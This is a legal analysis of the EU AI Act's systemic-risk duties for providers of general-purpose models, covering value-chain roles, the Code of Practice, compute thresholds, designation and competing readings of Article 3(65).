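# Systemic Risk in the EU AI Act and What It Requires of General-Purpose Model Providers

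## Who the AI Act regulates along the value chain

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of it deals with products. It bans a few uses of AI and sets conditions for others, such as scoring exams or helping decide who gets a loan. Chapter V covers the companies that develop large general-purpose models, which are used in chatbots and many other products. Article 55 requires the companies with the most capable models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". These are, roughly, large-scale harms that come with the most advanced capabilities and can spread through everything built on a model.

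The scope of that duty is not obvious. A developer might have to account for what its model can do, or for what happens across the Union once thousands of businesses have built on the model. Several other companies usually stand between the developer and the people affected, and each has a different legal position.

### Models and systems

In practice, a model is a large file of numbers plus the code that runs it. Almost everyone who uses a model does so through an AI system, which combines the model with an interface, instructions, filters and often tools such as web search or a company database. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on GPT models.

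The definitions in the *EU AI Act* (2024) follow this split. An AI system is machine-based and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model has "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream systems. Because generality is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The rule has exceptions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, even if its training took ten times as many operations.

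The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 amendment, changed much of the Act but not these definitions. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps the original wording for "system", "provider" and "deployer".

### From the developer to the job applicant

Suppose a company in California trains a general-purpose model. A cloud company sells businesses in Europe access to that model and dozens of others. A software firm in Rotterdam buys access to the model and uses it to build a product that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. A supermarket chain in Spain uses the product to fill warehouse jobs. A woman in Zaragoza applies for one of the jobs and never hears back.

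The Californian company is the model provider. Under Article 3(3), a provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the Union market under their own name, whether for money or free. A provider based outside the Union has the same duties and must also appoint a representative in the Union. "Placing on the market" means making the model available there for the first time. The European Commission interprets this broadly to include, for example, offering the model as a download, through a cloud service, in a chatbot, or through an API (an interface through which one program calls another). A model that its developer uses only internally can also count if that use is essential to a service the developer provides to others.

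A developer that sells its model only in America is still the model's provider under the Act if an American customer puts the model into a product and sells that product in the Union. If the developer has clearly and unequivocally ruled out use of the model on the Union market, the customer becomes the provider instead.

The cloud company is harder to classify. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer who uploads a model to a repository hosted by someone else remains the provider. The same should be true of a developer whose model is listed in a reseller's catalogue. Article 3(7) defines a distributor as a company that makes an AI *system* available, not a model. So a company that only resells access to another company's model seems to fit none of the roles defined in Article 3 and to have no duties under Chapter V, although it may know the model's customers better than the developer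 does.

The Rotterdam firm is the provider of an AI system. Because it has integrated someone else's model, it is also a downstream provider. If it fine-tunes the model, which means training it further, on old CVs and hiring decisions, it also becomes a downstream modifier and in principle could become the provider of a new general-purpose model. For the European Commission, this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is again compute, and the threshold is more than a third of what the original training took. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the firm would have to use more than 2 × 10^25. If a firm neither knows the original figure nor can estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is instead a third of 10^25.

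Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below these thresholds, and the Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might meet the criterion at that time. The one-third threshold is only indicative in the Guidelines but reads like the condition itself in the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A modifier that meets the criterion takes on a provider's documentation and copyright duties, limited to its own changes. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the Article 55 duties.

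The supermarket chain is the deployer because it uses an AI system under its own authority and not for private purposes. The applicant is an "affected person". She has not used the system, may not know it exists, and has no dealings with the company whose model processed her CV.

One company can hold several of these roles. If the Californian developer sold its own CV-ranking tool, it would be the provider of both the model and the system. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, would then supervise it in both roles. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended that arrangement to separate providers in the same corporate group. In the original example, a national authority supervises the independent Rotterdam firm's system, so no single supervisor covers the whole chain.

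### Rules for uses and rules for models

The Act regulates AI systems according to their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sorts them into four levels of risk, from banned practices down to minimal risk, and gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of the high-risk level. A product that used the same model to write supermarket newsletters would not be high-risk. The classification usually depends on the system's "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) ties to the use its provider has specified in instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

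The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act regulated AI only by its use, which fits a general-purpose model badly. The Californian company did not build its model for a particular purpose. The model drafts emails and writes code as well as ranking applicants, and a law organised only by use would put most of the duties on firms like the one in Rotterdam, which did not train the model and cannot see how the developer trained it. The Commission gives a similar reason for the separate rules. It says that because these models go into many downstream systems, their providers have particular responsibilities, including telling the firms that build on them what the models can and cannot do.

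The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the gap hard to ignore. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position with duties for developers of "foundation models". That autumn, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for models and preferred codes of conduct. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on the two-tier compromise that became Chapter V, with modest duties for every general-purpose model and heavier ones for the most capable.

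The lower tier is Article 53. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a legal reference page for education technology, reproduces it from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Every model provider must:

- keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give information to companies that intend to build the model into their systems;
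- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk. None of the duties on this list requires a provider to assess or reduce the danger its model poses.

Article 55 adds to the duties in Article 53, but only for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to this class. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The broadest duty, in point (b), is to assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level.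 It covers risks that may stem from a model's development, its placing on the market, or its use.

The difficulty is that the provider develops the model in California, where it can oversee the work, but others use it in Rotterdam and Spain, in products the provider did not design and on data it may never see. Yet Article 55 does not apply to either the software firm or the supermarket chain. If anyone in the chain has to consider the effects of hundreds of employers ranking applicants with the same model, it is the model provider.

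### The Act, the Guidelines and the Code

Three texts describe what a model provider has to do, and they do not have equal force.

The Act is binding law in every member state, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it authoritatively. The Guidelines of July 2025 do not bind providers or the courts, but they matter because the European Commission has committed to basing its enforcement of the Act on their interpretation.

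The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also of July 2025, is voluntary. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's press release *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright address Article 53, and its chapter on safety and security addresses Article 55. The Commission concluded in an opinion of 1 August 2025 that the Code meets the requirements of both articles, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

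A provider that signs the Code of Practice can use it to demonstrate compliance, but signing does not create a presumption of conformity, contrary to what some commentators write. Under EU product law, that presumption means that if a manufacturer follows an official harmonised standard, its product is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Articles 53(4) and 55(2), in the text that Eduverse reproduces, allow a provider to rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published, but they attach the presumption only to standards. The European Parliament and Council of the EU confirmed this in recital 41 of the Omnibus, where they wrote that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Code's own objectives, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Code of Practice* page, also state that adherence "does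 not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

The Omnibus also took away the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, which would have given it general validity across the Union. The Guidelines still describe that power, and Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code. Recital 41 fills the hole by providing that companies should be able to rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate. (It cites Article 54(2) where it must mean 55(2), since Article 54 is about authorised representatives.)

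Signing the Code has practical benefits. The European Commission has committed to focusing on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other means, for instance through a gap analysis comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. A company that signs only some chapters gets these benefits only for those chapters.

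A signatory could therefore comply fully with the Code and still breach Article 55 if a court found that the article requires more. The Code is good evidence of what the Commission will accept for now, but it cannot determine the scope of the duty.

### When the rules apply

A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change Articles 111(3) and 113(b), which set the dates for general-purpose models.

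| Rules | Who in the example | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter V duties, models placed on the market from 2 August 2025 | Model provider | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's enforcement powers over model providers, including fines | Model provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Chapter V duties, models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | Model provider | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk rules for uses such as recruitment | Software firm and employer | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |

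For the first year, nobody could enforce model providers' duties. The European Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that enforcement has begun.

Because of the postponement, the firm that built the CV-ranking product and the chain that uses it have no duties under the high-risk rules until December 2027, although the developer in California has enforceable duties under Chapter V before then. The gap may last longer for high-risk systems put on the market before that date, because the amended Article 111(2) applies the high-risk rules to them only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

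The extra time for older models should matter less as companies replace them, but it may also cover new versions of those models. The European Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run through all later development by its provider, and it applies the 2027 date to an older model's entire lifecycle. A provider that released a model in the spring of 2025 and has kept fine-tuning it may therefore have until August 2027 to comply, even for a version released last month.

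## The wording of the systemic-risk definition

Article 55 covers only "systemic risks", so its scope depends on what that term means. Article 3(65) defines it in a single sentence of just under sixty words, and most of its phrases allow more than one reading. Christoph Winter, who edits a scholarly commentary on Chapter V, similarly says in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most important rules on general-purpose AI have more than one reasonable interpretation.

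### Risk as probability and severity

A systemic risk is a kind of risk, and Article 3(2) defines "risk" throughout the Act as a combination of the probability and severity of a harm (European Commission, *Article 3*).

The Act has no formula for combining probability and severity. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, multiply them. By that method, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people counts the same as ten certain deaths. The wording also permits a provider to give extra weight to severity, which would make the accident the greater risk.

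The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) does not define "harm" in Article 3, but recital 5 describes it as material or immaterial, including physical, psychological, societal or economic harm. A loss of public trust in elections could therefore count even if nobody was injured or lost money.

This breadth matters because the dangers associated with general-purpose models differ so much. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares catastrophic misuse with the effects of bias in a widely used model, both of which are risks under Article 3(2). Experts disagree about how likely the catastrophe is and how severe it would be. The bias would do less damage, but according to the study that damage is almost certainly happening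 already.

### How the sentence fits together

Article 3(65) then narrows the field. To be systemic, a risk must:

- be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which are roughly the capabilities of the most advanced ones;
- have "a significant impact on the Union market";
- be one that "can be propagated at scale" along the value chain.

The market impact can come from the models' reach or from their harmful effects, including effects that have not happened yet but that a provider could reasonably foresee. The harm may be to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to public security, or to society more broadly.

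Under the definition, a model's impact on the Union market can come from either its reach or its harmful effects. If half the banks in the Union ran their payment checks on the same model and it failed for a day, trade would suffer because so many businesses depend on the model, even though nobody would fall ill or lose a right. If a model with few users helped one of them make a pathogen, the market impact would come from the damage to public health, despite the model's small reach.

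Under Article 3(2), there is no risk without some probability of harm, so a model's popularity alone does not create systemic risk. A widely used model that could not harm anyone might transform the market without posing a risk in this sense.

The definition leaves unclear whether "having a significant impact" describes the risk or the models. In "due to their reach", "their" is plural, so it cannot refer to the risk. It most likely refers to the models, and "having a significant impact" might describe them too. A provider would then have to ask only whether the models affect the market, not whether each risk could. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page uses nearly the same phrase, clearly to describe a model. Hacker and colleagues apply the phrase to the risk, as does the Code of Practice. That seems the better reading, because harm to public health or fundamental rights results from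 a risk.

The clause about propagation has a similar problem. It follows the list of negative effects with no "and" before it, so it may apply only to those effects. Hacker and colleagues insert an "and" when they quote the definition, which makes propagation a condition for every systemic risk. The difference is probably small in practice, since a risk that qualifies because of reach has usually spread widely already.

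Theodoros Karathanasis, a research fellow whose abstract appears in the Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, objects to the definition's use of both "high-impact" and "significant impact". The two phrases are easy to confuse, but the first describes a capability and the second describes an effect on the market. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with other models, so a capability can be high-impact before it has affected anyone. The Act sets no threshold for "significant impact".

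The Act does not define "reach." Röttger and colleagues propose counting the people who interact directly with a model and excluding those who only receive a decision based on its output. They exclude indirect exposure because counting it would put every internet user within reach of the major models. Their count is a sensible measure of use but a poor measure of who might be harmed, since it includes the recruiters at the Spanish supermarket chain but not the applicant in Zaragoza.

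### What recital 110 adds

Recitals, the numbered explanations that come before the articles of an EU law, are not binding. The Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a recital cannot justify departing from the articles. A recital can help a court choose between readings that the wording of an article allows. Recital 110, which deals with systemic risk, therefore cannot remove a condition from Article 3(65), and a danger mentioned in the recital is not automatically systemic.

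*Recital 110*, on the European Commission's website, gives two lists of examples of systemic risks. The first includes major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The second draws on "international approaches" and includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that escape human control or copy themselves, harmful bias, disinformation and loss of privacy. The legislators left the range of risks open with the words "include, but are not limited to".

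Some of these dangers need only one capable model and one malicious person, while others become serious as harms accumulate. A single discriminatory text does limited harm, for example, and it would take a great many to compare with the disruption of a critical sector.

The recital also states that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". Risk can therefore grow even when the model does not change. If the Rotterdam firm's CV-ranking product goes from ten customers to ten thousand, the systemic risk may be larger although the model's capabilities are the same. Among the other influences the recital lists, reliability, fairness and autonomy are largely properties of the model, while conditions of misuse and "release and distribution strategies" depend on what people do with it. A provider could not discover the latter two by testing the model in a laboratory.

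This passage of the recital supports the view that the duty extends to effects across the Union. But it has to fit with the binding text, which requires a systemic risk to be specific to advanced capabilities. The recital therefore cannot turn a risk that any older model poses equally into a systemic one, although reach can make a systemic risk larger.

Recital 110's final example is an event that starts a "chain reaction" serious enough to harm up to a whole city, field of activity or community. This is close to what bankers mean by systemic risk, where one failure sets off others. A breakdown across one city seems to be enough, although Article 55(1)(b) is about risks "at Union level". The two are consistent if "Union level" means that the provider must look for risks across all the member states, but each harm need not extend that far. A blackout in Zaragoza could then count, provided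 it significantly affected the Union market.

### Two readings of "Union market"

Whether it did depends on what counts as an effect on the market. On a narrow reading, only economic effects count, such as lost trade or higher prices. On a broad reading, the market includes the rights and laws that hold it together, so serious damage to those also counts.

The case for the narrow reading starts from the EU's powers, since the Union can legislate only where its treaties allow it to. Most of the AI Act is based on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Union harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. A few restrictions on law enforcement are based on a separate power over personal data. In recital 3, the European Parliament and Council explain that differing national rules on AI could split up the internal market. If Chapter V is based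 on the power to regulate that market, it would make sense for the risks it covers to be market risks. Hacker and colleagues set out this argument, and mention the Act's origins in product safety law, before they reject it.

Article 114 requires the law as a whole to improve the market, but it does not require every harm the law prevents to be economic. Article 114(3) even requires the Commission to aim for a high level of protection of health, safety, consumers and the environment in its proposals. Hacker and colleagues add that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also rests on Article 114 and has no market condition in its rules on systemic risk. But that comparison also supports the opposite reading, because the legislators knew they could leave the condition out and still included it in the AI Act.

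The broad reading relies on Article 1, which combines the aim of a working internal market with a high level of protection for health, safety and the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Hacker and colleagues argue that the Union market is a "constitutionally instituted and legally designed space", constituted in part by fundamental rights, and has never been only a place for buying and selling. They also point out that the Act applies to much that is not commerce. They prefer this reading but concede that the wording does not settle it, because Article 3(65) requires a market impact in addition to the harm.

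If every serious violation of rights is a market impact, as the broad reading implies, the phrase adds little, and lawyers try to avoid readings that leave words without a function. But the narrow reading fits recital 110 less well. The recital lists democratic processes beside economic security as a separate concern, and nothing in it suggests that damage to an election counts only if it affects trade. On balance, the broad reading is more convincing. The words "significant" and "Union" would still exclude small harms and purely private disputes.

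The readings usually cover the same harms, because harm on a large scale usually costs money. If hiring tools across the Union mark down women who have taken a career break, employers miss good candidates and the labour market works less well. Hacker and colleagues make this argument about biased hiring, and a similar one about credit. The readings differ over harms with no clear price. Röttger and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it, and so gradually shifts public opinion. On the narrow reading, a provider could leave that risk out of its assessment unless it foresaw an economic effect.

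Hacker and colleagues would eventually delete the market condition. Until then, they want guidelines or a new recital to confirm the broad reading.

### What spreads, and through whom

The Act does not define "value chain" either. Hacker and colleagues read the phrase as referring to "vertical" spread, from a model into the services built on it, as opposed to the "horizontal" spread of content among a platform's users.

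Both flaws and capabilities can spread this way. If the Californian model marks down applicants with career gaps, the Rotterdam firm's product may inherit the flaw, and so may every other hiring product built on the model, even if none of those firms makes a mistake of its own. Similarly, a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software may bring that skill to a customer-service assistant whose maker never wanted it. Harm can also spread from firm to firm, for instance when an attack on one stops its customers from working, but it then spreads through ordinary business ties rather than from model to product.

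*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) describes models as generating the potential for systemic risk and systems as realising it. This distinction helps explain how a risk can propagate. Each new product gives the same flaw or capability more opportunities to cause harm, which raises the probability of harm, part of the definition of risk in Article 3(2). Because the definition of systemic risk uses the word "can", a model that nobody has built on yet already meets the propagation condition if its flaws or capabilities would carry over into products.

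The value-chain wording is harder to apply when a direct user of the provider's own chatbot causes harm, because no other company stands between them. An example is a man in Lyon who uses the Californian company's chatbot to plan a chemical attack. This risk still passes along a value chain, because under Article 3(68), as given on the European Commission's page, a company that builds a system on its own model is a downstream provider. The developer therefore occupies two positions in the chain, as provider of the model and as provider of the chatbot built on it.

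In this case, access to the capability spreads at scale. Everyone with an account has it, and users of other products built on the same model may have it too. The attack would count as one instance of a systemic risk, even though it was a single act. One user is enough for a chemical or biological weapon, so excluding single acts would be hard to reconcile with recital 110, where lower barriers to such weapons are a leading example of systemic risk.

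The answer would change if the harm came from something found only in the chatbot, such as a faulty payment feature. Other products would not share that fault, which would have little to do with the model's capabilities.

### Energy use as a test case

Training and running large models takes a lot of electricity and water. Hacker and colleagues argue that the resulting environmental damage is a systemic risk under the Act, so it is a useful test case for the definition.

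Article 3(65) does not list the environment among the interests it names. Under Article 3(49), however, serious harm to the environment can make an event a "serious incident", so a provider could argue that the legislators left the environment out of the systemic-risk definition on purpose. But Article 1 lists environmental protection among the fundamental rights in the Charter. If "fundamental rights" has the same meaning in both places, the systemic-risk definition covers environmental damage. Heatwaves and polluted air also harm public health, which Article 3(65) lists separately.

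The market condition is no great obstacle to counting environmental damage as a systemic risk. On the broad reading, damage to a protected interest is enough if it is significant. On the narrow reading, the damage must have economic effects, and climate change has many. Hacker and colleagues cite work by the European Environment Agency and the European Central Bank on these effects. The two readings would differ only over damage with little economic effect, such as the loss of a wetland beside a data centre, which might well be too small to qualify on either reading.

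The propagation condition is harder for energy use to meet. Hacker and colleagues name it as one of the conditions for a systemic risk but do not apply it to energy use. The electricity for training is used once, in data centres that may be outside the Union, and the emissions then spread through the atmosphere rather than along a value chain. The duty, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page gives it, extends to risks that stem from a model's "development", but those risks still have to meet the definition.

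The energy used in running a model fits the definition better than the energy used in training it. Each product built on the model sends more requests to the data centre, so consumption rises as the model spreads along the value chain. Hacker and colleagues note that "reasoning" models use particularly large amounts of energy because they do more computing before they answer. Still, one model's emissions are a small part of the total, and it is doubtful that its energy use is "specific to" what it can do. A provider might reasonably assess the energy its customers' products use and leave out training, which would be an odd result for a rule about environmental harm.

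### Carey's objection

Carey argues that if careful readers can disagree this much about one example, the definition may be too vague to work as law. Lawmakers added systemic risk to the Act late, when nobody knew what harms general-purpose models would cause, and in Carey's view the term stands in for that ignorance. The Act makes this uncertainty a permanent part of the rules instead of resolving it, because the legal category can stretch to fit whatever comes up. Carey borrows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's phrase "empty formula-like obscurity" to describe such provisions, which leave every decision open while giving the impression that something is being done.

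Carey expects the companies that create the risk to make the decisions, since they have most of the expertise. They are likely to focus on risks they can measure, so threats to democracy or fundamental rights would receive less attention, even though the definition covers both.

Carey also sees a gap between the Act's rules for models and its rules for systems. A systemic risk may materialize in a product that counts as minimal-risk because of its intended purpose, and the product's maker has no duty to assess that risk. Carey is cautious about closing the gap with heavier duties on downstream firms, because those duties could overwhelm the smaller ones.

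The usual reply is that a precise definition would soon be out of date. A list of AI's dangers written in April 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act, would probably have missed much of what came with ChatGPT. The European Parliament and Council use this reasoning in recital 12, where they call for a definition of "AI system" that is flexible enough for rapid technical change. Carey partly accepts the point, agreeing that detailed rules make it harder for regulators to adapt. One of Carey's examples is an EU rule on the mesh size of fishing nets, which was based on the belief that sparing small fish would protect stocks. Scientists later questioned that belief.

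The reply defends open wording well, but it does not help a provider that has to decide today what to assess and can be fined for getting it wrong. How much this matters depends on the risk. Help with biological weapons falls within the definition on any plausible reading, so "empty" is too strong a word in that case. Carey's criticism is stronger for diffuse harms such as political bias and energy use, where a provider can make a respectable argument for leaving them out of its assessment.

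The European Commission (2025) lists the computing threshold for models with systemic risk among the parts of the Act that can be updated, and it regularly reviews whether the Act needs other changes, but only the legislators can amend the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). In the Digital Omnibus of July 2026, they revised the definition of a "safety component" and added two definitions of company size, but left "risk" and "systemic risk" unchanged. Until they amend the definition, it can be adapted to new technology only through interpretation, which begins with each provider's own assessment.

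## High-impact capabilities and the models they bring under the duty

Most model providers never have to make that assessment, because Article 55 binds only providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model normally falls into that class because it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

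A company whose model lacks high-impact capabilities will usually have no obligations under Article 55, however many people the model affects. Even if the model has them, the company must assess only the risks specific to those capabilities, because Article 3(65) defines systemic risk that way.

### Three readings of "specific to"

Hacker and colleagues find at least three ways to read that connection. An example of biased hiring shows how much they differ. Suppose the Californian model wrongly marks down 5 in every 100 applicants who have taken a career break, and a model from three years earlier wrongly marked down 6.

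Under what might be called the category reading, a risk is systemic only if its *type* is unique to the most advanced models. Biased hiring would not qualify, because older models discriminate too. But older models also gave some help with cyberattacks and disinformation, so this reading would exclude many of the dangers that recital 110 gives as examples of systemic risk.

Under the level reading, a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities if its probability and severity, taken together, are significantly greater in the most advanced models than in lesser ones. Biased hiring again does not qualify on these figures, because the newer model is slightly fairer. Help with biological weapons qualifies if the newest models give an attacker much more help than older ones did.

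On the possession reading, a risk qualifies if it comes from something the most advanced models can do, even if other models can do it too. The most advanced models can read and rank text, so the risk of biased hiring qualifies.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open formulation but conclude that the level reading prevails. That reading fits Article 3(2), where risk is a matter of degree, and recital 110, under which systemic risks grow with capabilities. They argue against the possession reading by citing the Commission's Guidelines and the Code of Practice, which lists narrower capabilities such as cyber offence, but neither text binds a court. Their better argument is that Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation counted.

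Under the level reading, a risk that is roughly the same in old and new models is not systemic, even if it is very high. Hacker and colleagues accept this as a matter of law but criticise it as policy. A provider also has to choose which older models to compare its own with, because the Act sets no baseline.

Much also depends on whether the comparison includes how the models are used. Employers may give a better model decisions they would never have given its predecessor. A newer model with a 5% error rate across ten million applications wrongs 500,000 people, while an older one with a 6% rate across ten thousand wrongs 600. If employers adopted the newer model because it was more capable, it is fair to argue that the level of risk rose with the capability, which would make biased hiring systemic on the level reading. A provider would answer that the increase comes from its sales rather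 than the model's capabilities. Recital 110 favours the first view, since it links systemic risk to reach as well as capabilities, but a provider that tests only the model's answers will not detect the added risk from wider use.

### The presumption and how to contest it

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it. Proving that a model matches the best in the world would be slow, so under Article 51(2) the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

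For some large language models, the European Commission accepts a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold. Estimates may be off by up to 30%.

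The total also includes compute used outside the main training run. If a developer uses a model to write 100 practice examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, unless the examples are publicly accessible. It does not have to count compute used for safety tests or for experiments run only to inform its researchers.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate their usage before the large pre-training run starts. Notification can therefore come months before the model is finished.

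With the notification, a provider may argue under Article 52(2) that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The obvious argument is that the model is not among the most advanced despite its compute. The provider bears the burden of proof and should submit actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission will consider, among other things, how far the model exceeds the threshold. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, those duties end from that point, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

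A provider can also concede that its model is among the most advanced but argue that it poses no systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues think the law must allow this argument because they consider high-impact capabilities necessary but not sufficient. They give the example of a model with near-perfect guardrails. The European Commission agrees that exceptions are possible, but not on the basis of safeguards, whether existing or planned. The Commission's position is stronger, because if good guardrails ended the duty, nobody would have to keep checking that they worked.

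A model trained with less compute can still have high-impact capabilities, and it joins the systemic-risk class as soon as it has them. But the Commission currently bases the duty to notify on compute alone, using either the 10^25 threshold or the separate one for modified models. The provider of a small but exceptionally capable model might therefore owe the full Article 55 duty without having to notify the Commission.

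### Designation, and whether reach is enough

The European Commission can bring such a model under the duty by designating it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, which include the model's size, training data, compute, benchmark results, autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

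The last two criteria are the number of registered end-users and whether the model has "a high impact on the internal market due to its reach". The EU AI Act presumes such an impact once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users based in the Union.

The criterion requires only that businesses have access to the model. If the cloud company in the hiring example has 10,000 registered business customers in Europe and adds the Californian model to its catalogue, the model may meet the criterion that day, before anyone has used it. But the presumption concerns market impact, not systemic risk. Meeting the criterion creates no duty until the Commission designates the model, and reach is only one of the criteria the Commission has to consider. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, user numbers determine which platforms the Commission designates.

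It is less clear whether the Commission could designate a mediocre model only because many businesses use it. The Act's wording gives some support for such a designation. Article 51(1)(b) covers models with "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those in point (a), so impact appears to be an alternative to capability. Under recital 111, a model should count as presenting systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach".

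The case against starts with the same recital, which takes as its premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". Article 51(1)(a) also mentions only capabilities, so it is unclear what an "equivalent" impact should be compared with. The recital also calls for an overall assessment of the Annex XIII criteria, which suggests that no single criterion should be decisive.

A more practical difficulty arises after designation, when Article 55 would require the provider to assess systemic risks. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, so if the model has none, there may be nothing to assess on the level reading. The provider of a cheap, biased and very popular model would then have a duty with almost no content. Reach alone can probably support a designation, but it cannot create the kind of risk the duty covers. Reach matters more for a model just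 short of the frontier, where it could tip the Commission's overall assessment.

The duties apply to a provider from the moment the Commission informs it of the designation. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new reasons.

### Modified models and models kept out of Europe

A company can also become subject to Article 55 without training a model from scratch. Under the European Commission's one-third criterion, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a Rotterdam firm further trains a Californian model that originally took 6 × 10^25 operations to train. The firm would have to use more than 2 × 10^25 operations to become a provider, so if it used 5 × 10^24, it would stay well below the threshold.

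Suppose instead that the Californian company keeps its figure secret and the firm cannot estimate it. The fallback threshold for modifying a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The firm is over that threshold, so it must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55, although it has done the same work as before and only the original provider's disclosure has changed.

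A firm that modifies an ordinary model can also turn it into one with systemic risk. If the original model took 8 × 10^24 operations to train and the firm adds 3 × 10^24, the firm becomes a provider because it has used more than a third of the original compute. The Commission's rules also count the compute used to train the original weights (the model's parameters), so the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which triggers the presumption.

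The European Commission justifies the one-third compute threshold partly on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. But the threshold does not account for the modification's purpose. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests may take very little compute and still change the risk a great deal. The Commission's underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That test could cover such training, but the threshold used as its indicator would not.

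It also matters who modifies the model. Many firms fine-tune through an API, sending their data to the original developer, which runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the firm or the developer has modified the model.

If the Rotterdam firm built its product on the model after the Californian company had excluded the Union market, the firm would become the model's provider even if it did not modify the model. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the firm would have to notify the Commission and assess the systemic risks of a model it did not train and may not be able to inspect. The rule closes a loophole, but it puts the duty on a company less able to perform it than the one that trained the model.

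### The moving frontier

Article 3(64) compares a model with the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever someone releases a more capable one. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem". A model could lose its classification because a competitor has overtaken it, even though its risks and uses have not changed. If progress stalled and many models had similar capabilities, it would be unclear which were "most advanced".

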